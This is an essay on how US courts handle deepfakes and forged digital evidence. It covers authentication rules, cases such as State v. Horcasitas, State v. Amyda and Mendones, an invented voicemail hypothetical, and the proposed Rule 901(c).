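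Detention before trial adds to the pressure to plead guilty, since someone in jail may get home sooner by pleading than by waiting to be acquitted. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who were assigned almost at random to stricter or more lenient bail judges. Release before trial reduced the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mostly because fewer people pleaded guilty. The study did not measure how many of the extra pleas came from innocent people, but it suggests that a fake that persuades a judge to refuse bail can make a conviction more likely even if no jury sees it.

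Some innocent people do plead guilty. In 2015, the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of people convicted in the United States and later cleared, found that about 15 percent of those people had pleaded guilty. That figure probably understates the problem, because a guilty plea usually ends the investigation and leaves less to appeal. If the evidence is a forged message, a plea may mean that nobody ever asks the phone company for its records.

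The defendant may also have to decide on a plea with limited information. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose material that undermines a witness's credibility before the defendant agrees to plead guilty. Even if police know that an accuser has previously lied about messages, the defendant may not learn this before making that agreement.

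### How a fake can produce real evidence

A fake can also lead people to make statements that themselves become evidence. If police show a suspect a fabricated video and he confesses, prosecutors can offer the confession without the video. If a witness sees the video and comes to believe she was there, she can testify that she was. Exposing the fake later does not automatically exclude the confession or the testimony.

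Two sets of experiments in Britain tested whether this can happen. In *Innocent but proven guilty* (2009), Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade had students play a computer gambling game. Students took play money from a "bank" when a green tick marked their answer correct, and returned money when a red cross marked it wrong. The researchers filmed them and edited the footage so that a student who had properly taken money after a tick seemed to take it after a cross. They then accused the students of cheating, showing some the doctored clip and telling others only that a video existed.

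All of the roughly 30 participants in the first experiment signed a confession, most at the first request. Even the students who had only heard about a video eventually signed, so seeing the clip was not necessary to get a signature. But those who saw it resisted less and were more likely to become convinced that they had cheated.

This is very different from confessing to murder. Signing had few consequences for the students, and anyone could have made that mistake in a fast game without noticing. A suspect is much less likely to accept that he stabbed somebody without noticing. The results probably apply best to minor or confusing events, especially where the suspect was drunk or exhausted, such as a text sent late at night after several drinks.

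Wade, Sarah Green and Nash then studied witnesses in *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?* (2010). Sixty people played a similar game, each next to a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. Afterwards the researchers falsely accused the partner of cheating. A third of the participants saw a doctored video of the partner cheating, a third were told that a video existed, and a third heard only the accusation. The researchers asked all of them to sign a statement against the partner, but told them to do so only if they had seen the cheating themselves.

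Nearly 40 percent of those who saw the video signed, and another 10 percent signed when asked again. Only 10 percent of those who had been told about the video without seeing it signed, as did about 5 percent of those who had heard only the accusation. With about 20 people in each group, the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the gap is large. Some people may have signed to be helpful rather than because they misremembered. In a real case their reason would make little difference, because police would have a signed statement that appeared to confirm the video but had resulted from it.

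American police may lie to suspects about the evidence. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the Supreme Court accepted a confession even though officers had falsely told the suspect that his cousin had confessed. In *State v. Cayward* (1989), a Florida appeals court ruled that police may not use fabricated documents to get a confession. Officers in that case suspected a 19-year-old man of sexually assaulting and killing his five-year-old niece. They typed two false laboratory reports stating that semen on the child's underwear was his, one on a state agency's stationery and the other on a private testing company's. He confessed after they showed him the reports.

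The trial judge excluded the confession, and the appeals court agreed. The appeals court thought a false document was different in kind from a spoken lie, partly because a document looks official and lasts, so it could stay in a police file, reach a journalist, or end up in court with nobody remembering that it was invented.

Later courts have split on whether to follow *Cayward*, so it is influential in a few states but is not a national rule. A New Jersey appeals court followed it in *State v. Patton* (2003), where a suspect confessed after hearing a recording police had made of an officer pretending to be an eyewitness. In *Sheriff v. Bessey* (1996), a case about a false laboratory report, Nevada's supreme court declined to adopt a flat ban and asked whether the police deception was likely to produce an untrue confession. A Virginia appeals court also allowed a confession after police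 used fake reports, in *Arthur v. Commonwealth* (1997).

The Florida judges were right to worry that fake documents could end up in court. In 2022, Virginia's attorney general announced that police in Virginia Beach had used forged forensic certificates in interrogations at least five times between 2016 and 2020. In one case, the forgery was presented to a court as evidence.

*Cayward* would probably not help a suspect who confesses after the police show him a fake made by a private person. The police have fabricated nothing and may sincerely believe the video is real. His lawyer would have to argue that the confession was involuntary, which is difficult if the officers were polite and honest. If that argument failed, the lawyer would have to persuade the jury that an innocent man had confessed.

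### An AI video at a sentencing hearing

Judges can consider a wide range of information at sentencing, including letters and hearsay, but constitutional due process requires the information to be reasonably reliable. On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals applied this requirement to an AI video of a dead man in *State v. Horcasitas*. The video was acknowledged to be AI-generated, so it was not a deepfake, but the court's reasoning is relevant to deepfakes too.

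Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in 2021. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but the verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). At sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video her husband had made, in which a likeness of her brother, with an imitation of his voice, spoke words she had written. The likeness said it was an AI recreation, told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness, and called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was.

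No one had much time to consider whether this was proper. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reported that Wales told the family's lawyer about the video only the night before. Wales recalled in KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026) that the judge first saw it in the courtroom. The defence did not object.

The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and that he felt the forgiveness was genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the most he could give because prosecutors had not alleged any aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

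Because Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, the appeals court could step in only for fundamental error, which requires a serious mistake that caused harm. His lawyer argued that the recreation gave invented words undeserved authority. The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and sincerely believed he would have said these things. It also cited something Pelkey had written, which another brother read in court and which was consistent with the script. According to *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026), both the state and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales.

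The three judges upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. They compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court decision about the murder of a police officer. Those photographs showed the officer's children at his grave, and the court in *Rose* had thought them close to the limit of what was allowed. But the photographs showed a real event, while the video, the judges wrote, showed a version of the victim and his thoughts that came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister". They did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the video.

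The state's argument came down to whether Wales had guessed correctly, and she may well have. But her script is evidence of what she believes her brother would have said, and the video presented it as his own statement. A judge who hears Wales describe her brother's forgiving nature can allow for her grief and for how well she knew him. That is much harder when the words seem to come from him.

This is also why disclosure did not solve the problem. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, identifies the defect as attribution, because the video credited the sister's imagined statements to the victim. Everyone in the room knew that a computer had produced the image, but they could not tell from that whose opinions they were hearing, and the figure claimed that it truly represented Pelkey. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the judges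 wrote. Lang's reaction is decent evidence for their view, because he had heard the disclosure and still credited the forgiveness to Pelkey.

The appeals court's reasoning about harm is less convincing. The figure in the video forgave Horcasitas, and Lang remarked that he had not heard it ask for the maximum sentence. Pelkey's family had asked for the maximum, and family and friends had sent Lang nearly 50 letters, as CBS News reported in 2025. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although the passage that the appeals court quoted refers to it several times. The appeals judges conceded that they could not tell exactly how the video affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it played a role. That is plausible, because a likeable, forgiving victim can make a killing seem worse, and Wales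 said she wanted to sway the judge.

A defendant could use the same reasoning against a secret fake, such as a forged voicemail in which he boasts about the crime, because a recording of something he never said is even less reliable than a sister's honest guess. But he would first have to prove that the voicemail was fake, possibly at the same hearing where it was first played to him. Horcasitas did not have to prove that the video was synthetic, because it opened with a statement that it was.

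The ruling came almost seventeen months after Horcasitas filed his appeal, according to the docket in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026). In early October 2026, the new sentencing had no firm date. Gault reported that Lang would preside again and that Wales was ready to read the same script in her own voice.

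## How a court authenticates a message or recording today

At trial the rules of evidence do apply, and Rule 901(a) sets a low threshold for authenticity. How hard it is to meet depends on what the party offering an item claims it is. Prosecutors who offer a screenshot only as a picture found on a woman's phone have almost nothing to prove. If they offer it as a threat the defendant wrote, they need some evidence that he wrote it.

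Most states have similar rules. Hruska (2026), in a *Drake Law Review* article on social media evidence, calls the burden under Iowa's rule "not high".

### How the judge screens the evidence

The low threshold comes from Rule 104(b), which covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. The judge considers all the evidence on that fact together and can admit an item on the promise of later proof. If the proof never arrives, the judge can tell jurors to disregard the item, although by then they have seen or heard it.

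Lawyers on both sides accept most exhibits as authentic, so the question usually comes up only if someone objects. A convincing fake may therefore go unchallenged, and a lawyer who doesn't object at trial will struggle to raise the point on appeal. If the defence does object, the judge will still admit the item as long as a reasonable juror could believe it is genuine despite its flaws. The defence can then show the jury any flaws it has found.

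### Witnesses, voices and private details

Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of adequate proof, and one can be enough. In the simplest, a witness with knowledge, such as the person who took a photograph or received a text, testifies that the exhibit is what it appears to be. This works well when the witness is honest and was there. But a person who forged a message thread can also testify that it is real, deterred only by the risk of a perjury charge.

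Another example allows anyone who has heard a person speak, even over the phone, to identify that person's voice on a recording without any training. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a dispute over a settlement agreement in a federal court in Virginia, the defendant called a recorded phone call a deepfake. After a hearing, the court found the recording authentic because someone who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. Daniel Capra (2026), a law professor and the reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, criticised this standard as too low for deepfakes, since they can fool people who know the voice. He is right, because a good clone removes most of the value of the identification even if the witness is sincere.

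The party offering an item can also authenticate it by its distinctive characteristics, taken together with the circumstances. A text might use the defendant's nickname for his sister, misspell the words he always misspells, and answer a question someone had asked him an hour earlier. Courts have long accepted this kind of proof because a stranger would find it hard to get all those details right. But a former partner would already know many of them, and a language model given a few hundred real messages can reproduce the spelling. The method therefore offers the least protection against people close to the defendant, who are also the most likely to hold a grudge.

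A party can also authenticate an item under Rule 901(b)(9), with evidence that a process or system gives accurate results. For example, a technician might explain how software copies the contents of a phone. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examined 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that dealt with this method. The party offering the evidence had used it in only two of them. Thirteen of the opinions mentioned a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the item. Since the essay looked only at opinions that mentioned the technical method, it probably understates how often courts rely on a person's word alone.

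Proof that a process works does not show that the material put through it was genuine. Software that copies a phone correctly will also copy any fake stored on it. A defendant may also be unable to inspect the equipment used. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a defendant who said that wiretap recordings were fabricated asked to inspect the equipment that had captured them. A federal court in California refused the inspection, which might have supported his claim, because prosecutors would be able to authenticate the recordings by describing the system and he could make his argument to the jury.

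### Who wrote the message

Courts have been stricter about social media accounts since well before generative AI. In *Griffin v. State* (2011), Maryland prosecutors tried Antoine Griffin for a fatal shooting in a bar. One of their witnesses had changed his account since an earlier trial, and explained that Griffin's girlfriend, Jessica Barber, had threatened him. To support this, prosecutors used a printed page from the social network MySpace, which warned that "snitches get stitches". The profile used a pseudonym, but it had a photograph of the couple and Barber's date of birth and home town.

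Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial because anyone who knew Barber could have opened an account with those details, or used her password, and the prosecutors had done nothing to rule this out. The court suggested that they could have searched Barber's computer, obtained records from MySpace, or asked her whether she wrote the page. She had testified for the prosecution, but nobody had asked her about it.

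The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New York, reached a similar result in *United States v. Vayner* (2014). Aliaksandr Zhyltsou was on trial for emailing a forged birth certificate to Vladyslav Timku, who testified against him. Prosecutors offered a page from VK, a Russian social network, to connect Zhyltsou to the email address. The page showed his name, photograph and work history, and a Skype username that matched the address. The judges compared the page to a flyer found on the street with his details on it. They threw out the conviction because Timku and other people also knew those details and could have made the page.

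A name and a photograph were not enough in these cases. They show whom a page is about but are weak evidence of who wrote it, since an impersonator would start with both.

*Tienda v. State* (2012) reached the opposite result. Ronnie Tienda was convicted of murder in Texas based partly on MySpace pages, although nobody had seen him write them. But much more than a name tied the pages to him. They had many photographs of him, including one with the ankle monitor he wore while awaiting trial, and messages complaining about the monitor and about people who had informed on him. They also linked to a song played at the victim's funeral. The email addresses in MySpace's records for the accounts resembled his name and nickname. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals accepted that an elaborate conspiracy could have produced all this, and left it to the jury to weigh that possibility.

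In 2012 such a conspiracy would have needed someone to keep up the impersonation for months. An AI model could now write a year of convincing posts in an afternoon. But it could not easily backdate them on the company's servers, so in a case like Tienda's the company's records are now probably better evidence than the content of the posts.

In *Sublet v. State* (2015), the Maryland court that had decided *Griffin* adopted the reasonable juror test that the Second Circuit had used in *Vayner*, so *Griffin* did not set a permanent higher standard for social media. But both *Griffin* and *Vayner* are good evidence that a low threshold can still exclude an exhibit if the judge requires a link to the person and not just a resemblance.

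### Certificates, copies and unfair prejudice

Some records can be authenticated without a live witness. Rule 902(11) lets a company certify its ordinary business records in writing. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has also allowed written certification of records generated by an electronic system, and Rule 902(14) of data copied from a device or file. The party offering the record must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect it. These certificates save the cost of calling technicians to confirm undisputed facts.

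A certificate for copied data usually compares hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. If the hashes match, the copy is exact. But if the original was a cloned voicemail, the certificate will correctly confirm an exact copy of a cloned voicemail. Company records have a similar limit. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), the Third Circuit held that a certificate from Facebook could not by itself prove who had written a set of chats, only that the messages had passed between particular accounts. (Prosecutors had enough other evidence of authorship, so the conviction stood.)

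Judges sometimes reject certificates. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a case in which prosecutors in New York offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages. The court would not admit them all in advance because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information.

Certified records can help an innocent defendant more than they help a forger. A phone company can certify that it has no record of a text, so the defendant does not have to pay for an employee to testify in court.

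A party normally needs the original to prove what a message or recording contains, but for electronic data, any accurate printout or screen display counts as an original. Rule 1003 also allows duplicates unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make using the duplicate unfair.

Iowa's supreme court applied that state's equivalent in *State v. Manning* (2025), an assault case. The only surviving surveillance video was a copy recorded by a police officer's body camera. The shop had supplied the wrong time stamps for the original, and the detective noticed too late to get the right footage, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The officer's testimony was not enough to authenticate the video, but the victim's testimony authenticated most of it, and the court allowed the copy because nobody seriously disputed the content, according to Justia's *Iowa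 Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*.

When a screenshot is forged, the whole dispute is about its content, and there may never have been an original. A party can object on that ground, but Rule 1008 leaves the question of whether an original ever existed to the jury, again under the low threshold.

The judge's last tool is Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value. Judges generally measure that value by how much the evidence would prove if the jury believed it. The Fifth Circuit held in *Ballou v. Henri Studios* (1981) that a judge may not use Rule 403 to exclude evidence just for being unconvincing. A fake confession or threat would prove a great deal if it were real, so Rule 403 is likely to help less against a better fake.

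### The video in *State v. Amyda*

On October 9, 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court applied the ordinary rules to a video that the defendant, Max Amyda, said might be a deepfake. A woman had received the video, which showed someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and her body, and identified Amyda from a distinctive tattoo on his hand. According to *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026), police never found the device that recorded the video and could not establish the file's history.

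Amyda argued that prosecutors needed a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the recording was made. He also objected that the video was a copy and that AI can now produce convincing fakes. The trial judge admitted the video, and a jury convicted Amyda of third-degree sexual abuse.

The supreme court unanimously affirmed the conviction in an opinion by Justice Mansfield, according to the law blog Iowa Appeals. The court held that the woman's detailed identification was enough circumstantial evidence for a jury to find the video genuine. As for the copy, Amyda's lawyer had cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video, and the court held that speculation did not raise a genuine question about the original.

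The court was probably right on the record it had. If prosecutors always needed the recording device or an eyewitness, a man who abused a sleeping woman could defeat the evidence by throwing away his phone. But the woman's identification is weaker than it looks, because she was asleep and could not remember the event. She could only confirm that the video showed her room, her body and his tattoo, and someone with photographs of all three could have put them in a fake. Without the device or the file's history, an innocent man in Amyda's position would have struggled to produce the evidence that the court wanted.

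New York's highest court took that worry more seriously in *Matter of M.S.* in February 2026. It held, four to three, that nobody had properly authenticated videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The furniture in the videos matched the real room, but the majority thought such matches had become "a more suspect form of authentication", because forgers usually start with real images. The majority also relied on the strange way the videos had come to light and the long time between their creation and recovery, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*. The videos had also been in the custody of someone with technical skills.

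The dissenters accused the majority of requiring an expert whenever a litigant says "deepfake", even without evidence. The two decisions are partly compatible, because someone in the New York case might have been able to make a fake, and Amyda's lawyer pointed to no such evidence. But they differ on how much a matching bedroom proves. New York has no equivalent code of evidence rules, so the New York decision is unlikely to change much in federal court.

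### The fake witness in *Mendones*

*Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025) is one of the first known cases in which a court caught a party offering a deepfake as real evidence. Ariel and Maridol Mendones had sued over housing in Alameda County, California, and represented themselves. They filed videos and altered images in support of a request to win without a trial, according to Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?*

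Two of the videos supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a third video of Haas that seemed to be real. She wrote in her order, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reproduced in part, that the accent, pacing, gestures and facial expressions were very different. The figure in the two fakes spoke in a monotone, chose odd words and did not pause where a person would, and its mouth did not match the speech. EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, quotes another part of the order that mentions a looping video feed.

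Other evidence further weakened the plaintiffs' case. At a hearing in June 2025, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect material had died or that she could not contact them. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 Plus running an old version of Apple's software. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) explains that her account depended on Apple's AI features, which needed a much newer phone. If accurate, as the judge assumed, the metadata ruled out this innocent explanation, though it did not prove that the video was fake. The altered photographs showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background from a doorbell camera.

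Kolakowski imposed a terminating sanction, which ended the plaintiffs' case for good. She reasoned that they had badly abused the court's trust and that others should see the consequences. Dismissal is a severe penalty for a plaintiff, but a witness who gives prosecutors fake evidence has no lawsuit to lose, so the threat of a perjury charge has to deter them instead.

The case offers little reassurance that courts would catch better fakes. Capra called this one of the worst deepfakes ever, and the judge had a genuine video of the same woman for comparison. The judge was also suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether they were authentic.

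### A threatening voicemail

In this invented case, Karen and Paul, who lived together for six years, are fighting over custody of their son. In March, Karen goes to the police with a 14-second voicemail that she says arrived at 11:40 on a Saturday night. A man's voice says that if she takes the boy to her mother's again, he will burn the house down with her in it. She emails the officer a copy of the audio file. Paul says he never left the message, but prosecutors charge him with making a threat. Nobody examines Karen's phone, and by the trial she has replaced it.

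A judge listens to a recording of a threat before the jury hears it. The voice sounds a little flat, there is no background noise, and the threat would be very useful to one side in a custody case, so the judge thinks the recording is probably a voice clone.

The judge will probably admit the voicemail anyway. Karen testifies that she received it and that the voice is Paul's, which she has heard every day for six years. Rule 901(b) lists both kinds of proof. The message also mentions her mother's house and their son, as a real message from Paul might. A reasonable juror could believe her, and under Rule 104(b) the judge's own opinion of her honesty does not count.

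Paul's lawyer has other objections, but they are not strong. The hearsay rule doesn't exclude a defendant's own words when prosecutors offer them. The emailed file is a duplicate, and after *Amyda* a court may well find that a bare denial and general remarks about AI raise no genuine question about the original's authenticity. If the original was lost, the rules allow a copy unless the party offering it lost or destroyed the original in bad faith. An objection of unfair prejudice under Rule 403 is weak because a real threat would be extremely strong evidence, and it would prejudice Paul mostly because he made it.

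An expert who testified that the voice was probably synthetic might not keep the recording out either, since jurors could still believe Karen over the expert. Phone company records might keep it out if they showed that no call from any number reached Karen's voicemail that night, because the judge could then conclude that no reasonable juror would accept her account. But if the records showed only that Paul's own phone made no such call, Karen could say he had borrowed one.

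So the jury hears the threat, and Paul has to persuade at least some of them to doubt it. He is his own most natural witness, but he has a right not to testify, and if he testifies, prosecutors can cross-examine him and perhaps bring up old convictions. Jurors will also compare his voice with the recording, and a good clone will match. Judge Erica Yew of California, whom the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes, worries that deepfakes could in practice shift the burden of proof, and asked, "are we now having to prove the negative?" Formally, prosecutors still have to prove the threat beyond a reasonable doubt, but a juror who has just heard it in Paul's voice may not feel much doubt.

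### Is the threshold too low?

The best argument for the low threshold is that Karen's honesty is a question for the jury. If the voicemail is the only significant evidence, a judge who excludes it because Karen seems to be lying has decided the whole case. Jurors judge witnesses' honesty in almost every trial, and here they can hear about the custody dispute and the missing phone before deciding whether to believe her.

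Cost is the other main argument for the low threshold, because many genuine victims and poor defendants could not afford an expert for every recording. Suppose a friend had sent Paul a video showing the two of them at a concert at 11:40 that night. Paul could get it admitted with the friend's testimony, under the same threshold used to admit the voicemail. Maryland's highest court held in *Mooney v. State* (2024) that the party offering evidence need not rule out every possibility that it is inauthentic, and it is hard to see how trials could work otherwise.

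The law professor Edward Cheng thinks the existing rules will cope even if deepfakes become common. Jurors trust recordings because recordings used to be hard to fake, and Cheng expects this trust to decline as faking gets easier. Jurors would then judge a recording mainly by the person who presents it. Capra replies that jurors could be fooled for a long time before they adjusted. He also objects that they would come to distrust real videos as much as fake ones, which is a serious problem for anyone whose only alibi is a real video.

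In a memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra argues that judges will be better than jurors at spotting deepfakes, partly because they will see more of them. That is plausible, but *Mendones* suggests that experience won't be enough without access to experts. Under the draft Rule 901(c), a judge would apply the preponderance standard once the opponent had offered actual evidence of fabrication.

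Some judges would tighten the existing test instead. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* (2026), a trial court had admitted home security footage with gaps of up to 22 minutes. Nobody testified about how the camera or software worked, or why parts were missing, and police had received the footage from someone connected to a potential suspect. The appeals court refused to rehear the case. A dissenting judge wrote that, given the advances in AI video, courts should be "more stringent in considering foundation", meaning proof that an item is genuine. The proof in this case would have been weak even without AI, since a person can delete 22 minutes of video without special software.

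The case against the low threshold is strongest for recordings like Karen's, where the accuser supplies both the recording and the only proof that it is genuine. *Vayner* offers a sensible approach to these. A cloned voice, like the name and photograph on a profile page, identifies the supposed speaker without showing who made the recording, so a court could ask for something more, such as a record of the call. But Rule 901(b) expressly lists recognition of a familiar voice as an example of adequate proof, and a trial judge who demanded more would run a real risk of reversal.

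## The proposed federal rule for alleged deepfakes

Draft Rule 901(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence is the most developed plan for letting judges demand more proof that evidence is authentic, but it is not law. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been studying deepfakes since 2023, and in May 2026 its chair, Furman, sent a working draft to the committee above it without asking for approval. Judges have already begun to cite the draft. In *Matter of M.S.*, the New York case about the videos that matched a real room, a dissenting judge quoted an earlier version as a more sensible approach than the majority's.

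### What the draft would require

Suppose one party (the proponent) offers a recording and the other (the opponent) says that AI made it. Under the draft, the opponent must first present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". This is the same low threshold that the proponent ordinarily has to meet, so a reasonable person must be able to conclude that generative AI fabricated at least part of the recording. If the opponent succeeds, the judge may admit the recording only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic. If the opponent fails, the proponent still needs to meet only the low threshold.

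The draft would change the result only for items that a judge thinks are probably fake but a reasonable juror could believe. It would not keep out a fake good enough to convince the judge.

The draft covers text and documents as well as video and sound, including items that normally need no witness, such as newspapers and certified records. But the opponent must claim that generative AI was involved. The draft defines generative AI as a computer system that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to create synthetic content. Capra took this wording from a 2023 executive order. One committee member complained that he could not tell what the definition covered.

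The narrow scope follows the advice of law professor Delfino (2025), who warned that a rule about "artificial intelligence" in general could expose genuine security footage to challenge just because someone had sharpened it with software. Capra's other reason for the narrow scope is that fakes made without generative AI are easier to detect.

That is probably true of video, but much less so of messages. Anyone can fake a screenshot with an ordinary image editor, and the person it accuses usually doesn't know which tool the forger used. Louis Jolly's accuser needed only fake Instagram accounts. Under the draft, the low threshold would still apply if a defendant had good evidence of that kind of forgery, but the higher standard would apply if the evidence showed equally well that a chatbot wrote the threats. Judge James Dever, who chairs the supervising committee, asked at the May meeting why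 the special burden should apply only to generative AI. Furman suggested covering every claim of fakery, which would also remove the need for a definition. Capra was reluctant because this would change settled law in many areas, including social media evidence.

The opponent must also give reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge excuses the failure to do so. Committee members did not want a fixed deadline, since signs of fakery can turn up at any time. They also agreed that the notice need not be in writing. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants, who don't want to reveal their trial strategy. But early notice may well help an innocent defendant, because it gives prosecutors time to discover that their witness has deceived them.

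### Why recognising a voice would not be enough

Each federal evidence rule has a committee note explaining how its drafters expect judges to apply it. In the draft note for Rule 901(c), the committee points out that the examples of adequate proof in Rule 901(b) were written for the low threshold. Once an opponent has produced real evidence of fabrication, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily show that the item is more likely than not authentic, because the witness "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake.

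Capra told the committee that the draft would have changed the result in *Burnley v. Valentin*, where identification by someone who knew the defendant's voice was enough to authenticate a disputed phone call. Whether the result would have changed depends on what evidence of fabrication the defendant could have produced. The judge might still have found the call genuine, but would have needed a better reason than a witness recognizing the voice.

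The committee's reasoning applies less well to a witness who was present at the event. A woman who filmed a fight on her own phone is unlikely to mistake a deepfake for her footage. She might be lying, but if the judge believes her, her testimony should be enough even under the higher standard. The word "ordinarily" allows this exception, and judges would need to apply it because many genuine recordings have no other evidence that they are authentic.

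### Karen's voicemail under the draft

In the invented case of Karen and Paul, the judge suspects that the threatening voicemail is a voice clone but would probably have to admit it as evidence under the current rules. Karen gave police only a copy and has since replaced her phone.

If Paul's lawyer only calls the voicemail a deepfake and explains how cheap voice cloning has become, the draft rule changes nothing. Karen's testimony still meets the low threshold, and the jury hears the threat.

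Now suppose Paul swears that he never left the message and produces a phone bill that shows no call to Karen that night. His lawyer also points to the custody dispute and the missing phone. A reasonable person could conclude from this evidence that the recording is fake, although it doesn't prove that Karen made it, since Paul could have borrowed a phone. Generative AI is by far the easiest way for someone like Karen to produce 14 seconds of speech in Paul's voice. The judge should therefore require prosecutors to show that the voicemail is more likely than not authentic.

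Karen's recognition of the voice will not ordinarily be enough, and the private details in the message add little because she knew them too. If prosecutors have nothing else, a judge who thinks the voicemail is probably a clone must exclude it, which would probably end the case.

Prosecutors could look for better evidence, such as a backup of Karen's old phone or a phone company record of a message left at 11:40. If they found it, the judge would probably admit the voicemail, and Paul could still tell the jury that it was fake. The search would also help Karen if she were telling the truth, because the record would be more persuasive than her word.

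But Karen could lose even if she is telling the truth. If Paul did use a borrowed phone and the company has deleted its records, the judge might exclude a real threat. The draft rule would help Paul only at trial, not when police decide whether to arrest him or a judge decides on bail.

### Two rival designs

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman proposed a different Rule 901(c) before the committee wrote its own. Grimm told Law360 in *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that courts had always had fake evidence, but never fakes that "so many people could produce so convincingly". The committee heard about the proposal at a meeting in April 2024 and considered it again that November, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025). UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* quotes the proposal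 as covering "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", which is broader than the current draft, so a forger's choice of software would have mattered less.

The version proposed in spring 2024 required the opponent to convince the judge that the item was more likely than not fake or altered. The judge could then admit it only if the proponent showed that its probative value (how much it helps to prove something) outweighed its prejudicial effect on the opponent. This reverses the usual balance under Rule 403, which favours admission unless the prejudice is substantially greater. The rationale is that jurors may find a vivid recording hard to disregard, even after hearing good reasons to doubt it.

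Capra did not like the proposal, according to EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*. The balancing test is clearly difficult to apply because the value of a recording depends on whether it is real. If the judge assumes that Karen's voicemail is genuine, it is extremely valuable and should go to the jury. If the judge thinks it is a clone, it has almost no value and there is nothing to balance. The test could even admit an item that the judge has just found to be probably fake.

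The committee's draft avoids this by having the judge decide whether the item is authentic. It also requires less of the opponent at the start, which matters a lot to someone like Paul. He can probably show that a reasonable person might think the voicemail is fake, but without the original phone, he would find it much harder to convince the judge that it probably is fake.

Delfino would move more power from the jury to the judge than either proposal would. Under the rule she first proposed in 2023, the judge alone would decide whether audiovisual evidence was genuine, and would instruct jurors to accept that decision. She worries that a convincing fake may fool jurors, and that a lawyer may use their knowledge of deepfakes to make them doubt a real recording. In 2025 she sent the committee a revised proposal, which she said balanced rigorous authentication against the burden on the parties.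 She warned in it that witness testimony and metadata checks might not reveal AI manipulation, and that people could use fakes to implicate others in crimes or to create false confessions.

Under the committee's proposal, the judge first decides whether to admit the item, and the jury can still decide whether it is fake. When a member asked whether the opponent could still argue that an item was fake after the judge had admitted it, Capra and Furman said yes. Furman compared this to a confession that the defendant says police forced out of him. A judge decides whether the jury may hear the confession, but the defendant can still tell jurors why they should not believe it. The Supreme Court protected that right in *Crane v. Kentucky* (1986).

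The committee's approach is better for innocent defendants. If the judge in Paul's case wrongly decided that the voicemail was real and told the jury to accept that, the jury would have little left to decide. The instruction might also violate his right to have a jury decide whether he made the threat. However, the committee's approach also lets guilty defendants keep denying that genuine recordings are real.

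### What federal judges have seen

Whether courts need any of these rules depends partly on how often the problem arises. In December 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, to find out. In January the Center sent a survey to every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, and to the judges of two specialised courts. It received 931 replies, a 45 percent response rate, and reported the results in March 2026.

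Only fifteen of those judges said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake. Over 2024 and 2025, ten had seen one challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Of the thirteen district and magistrate judges in this group, nine had seen such challenges only in civil cases.

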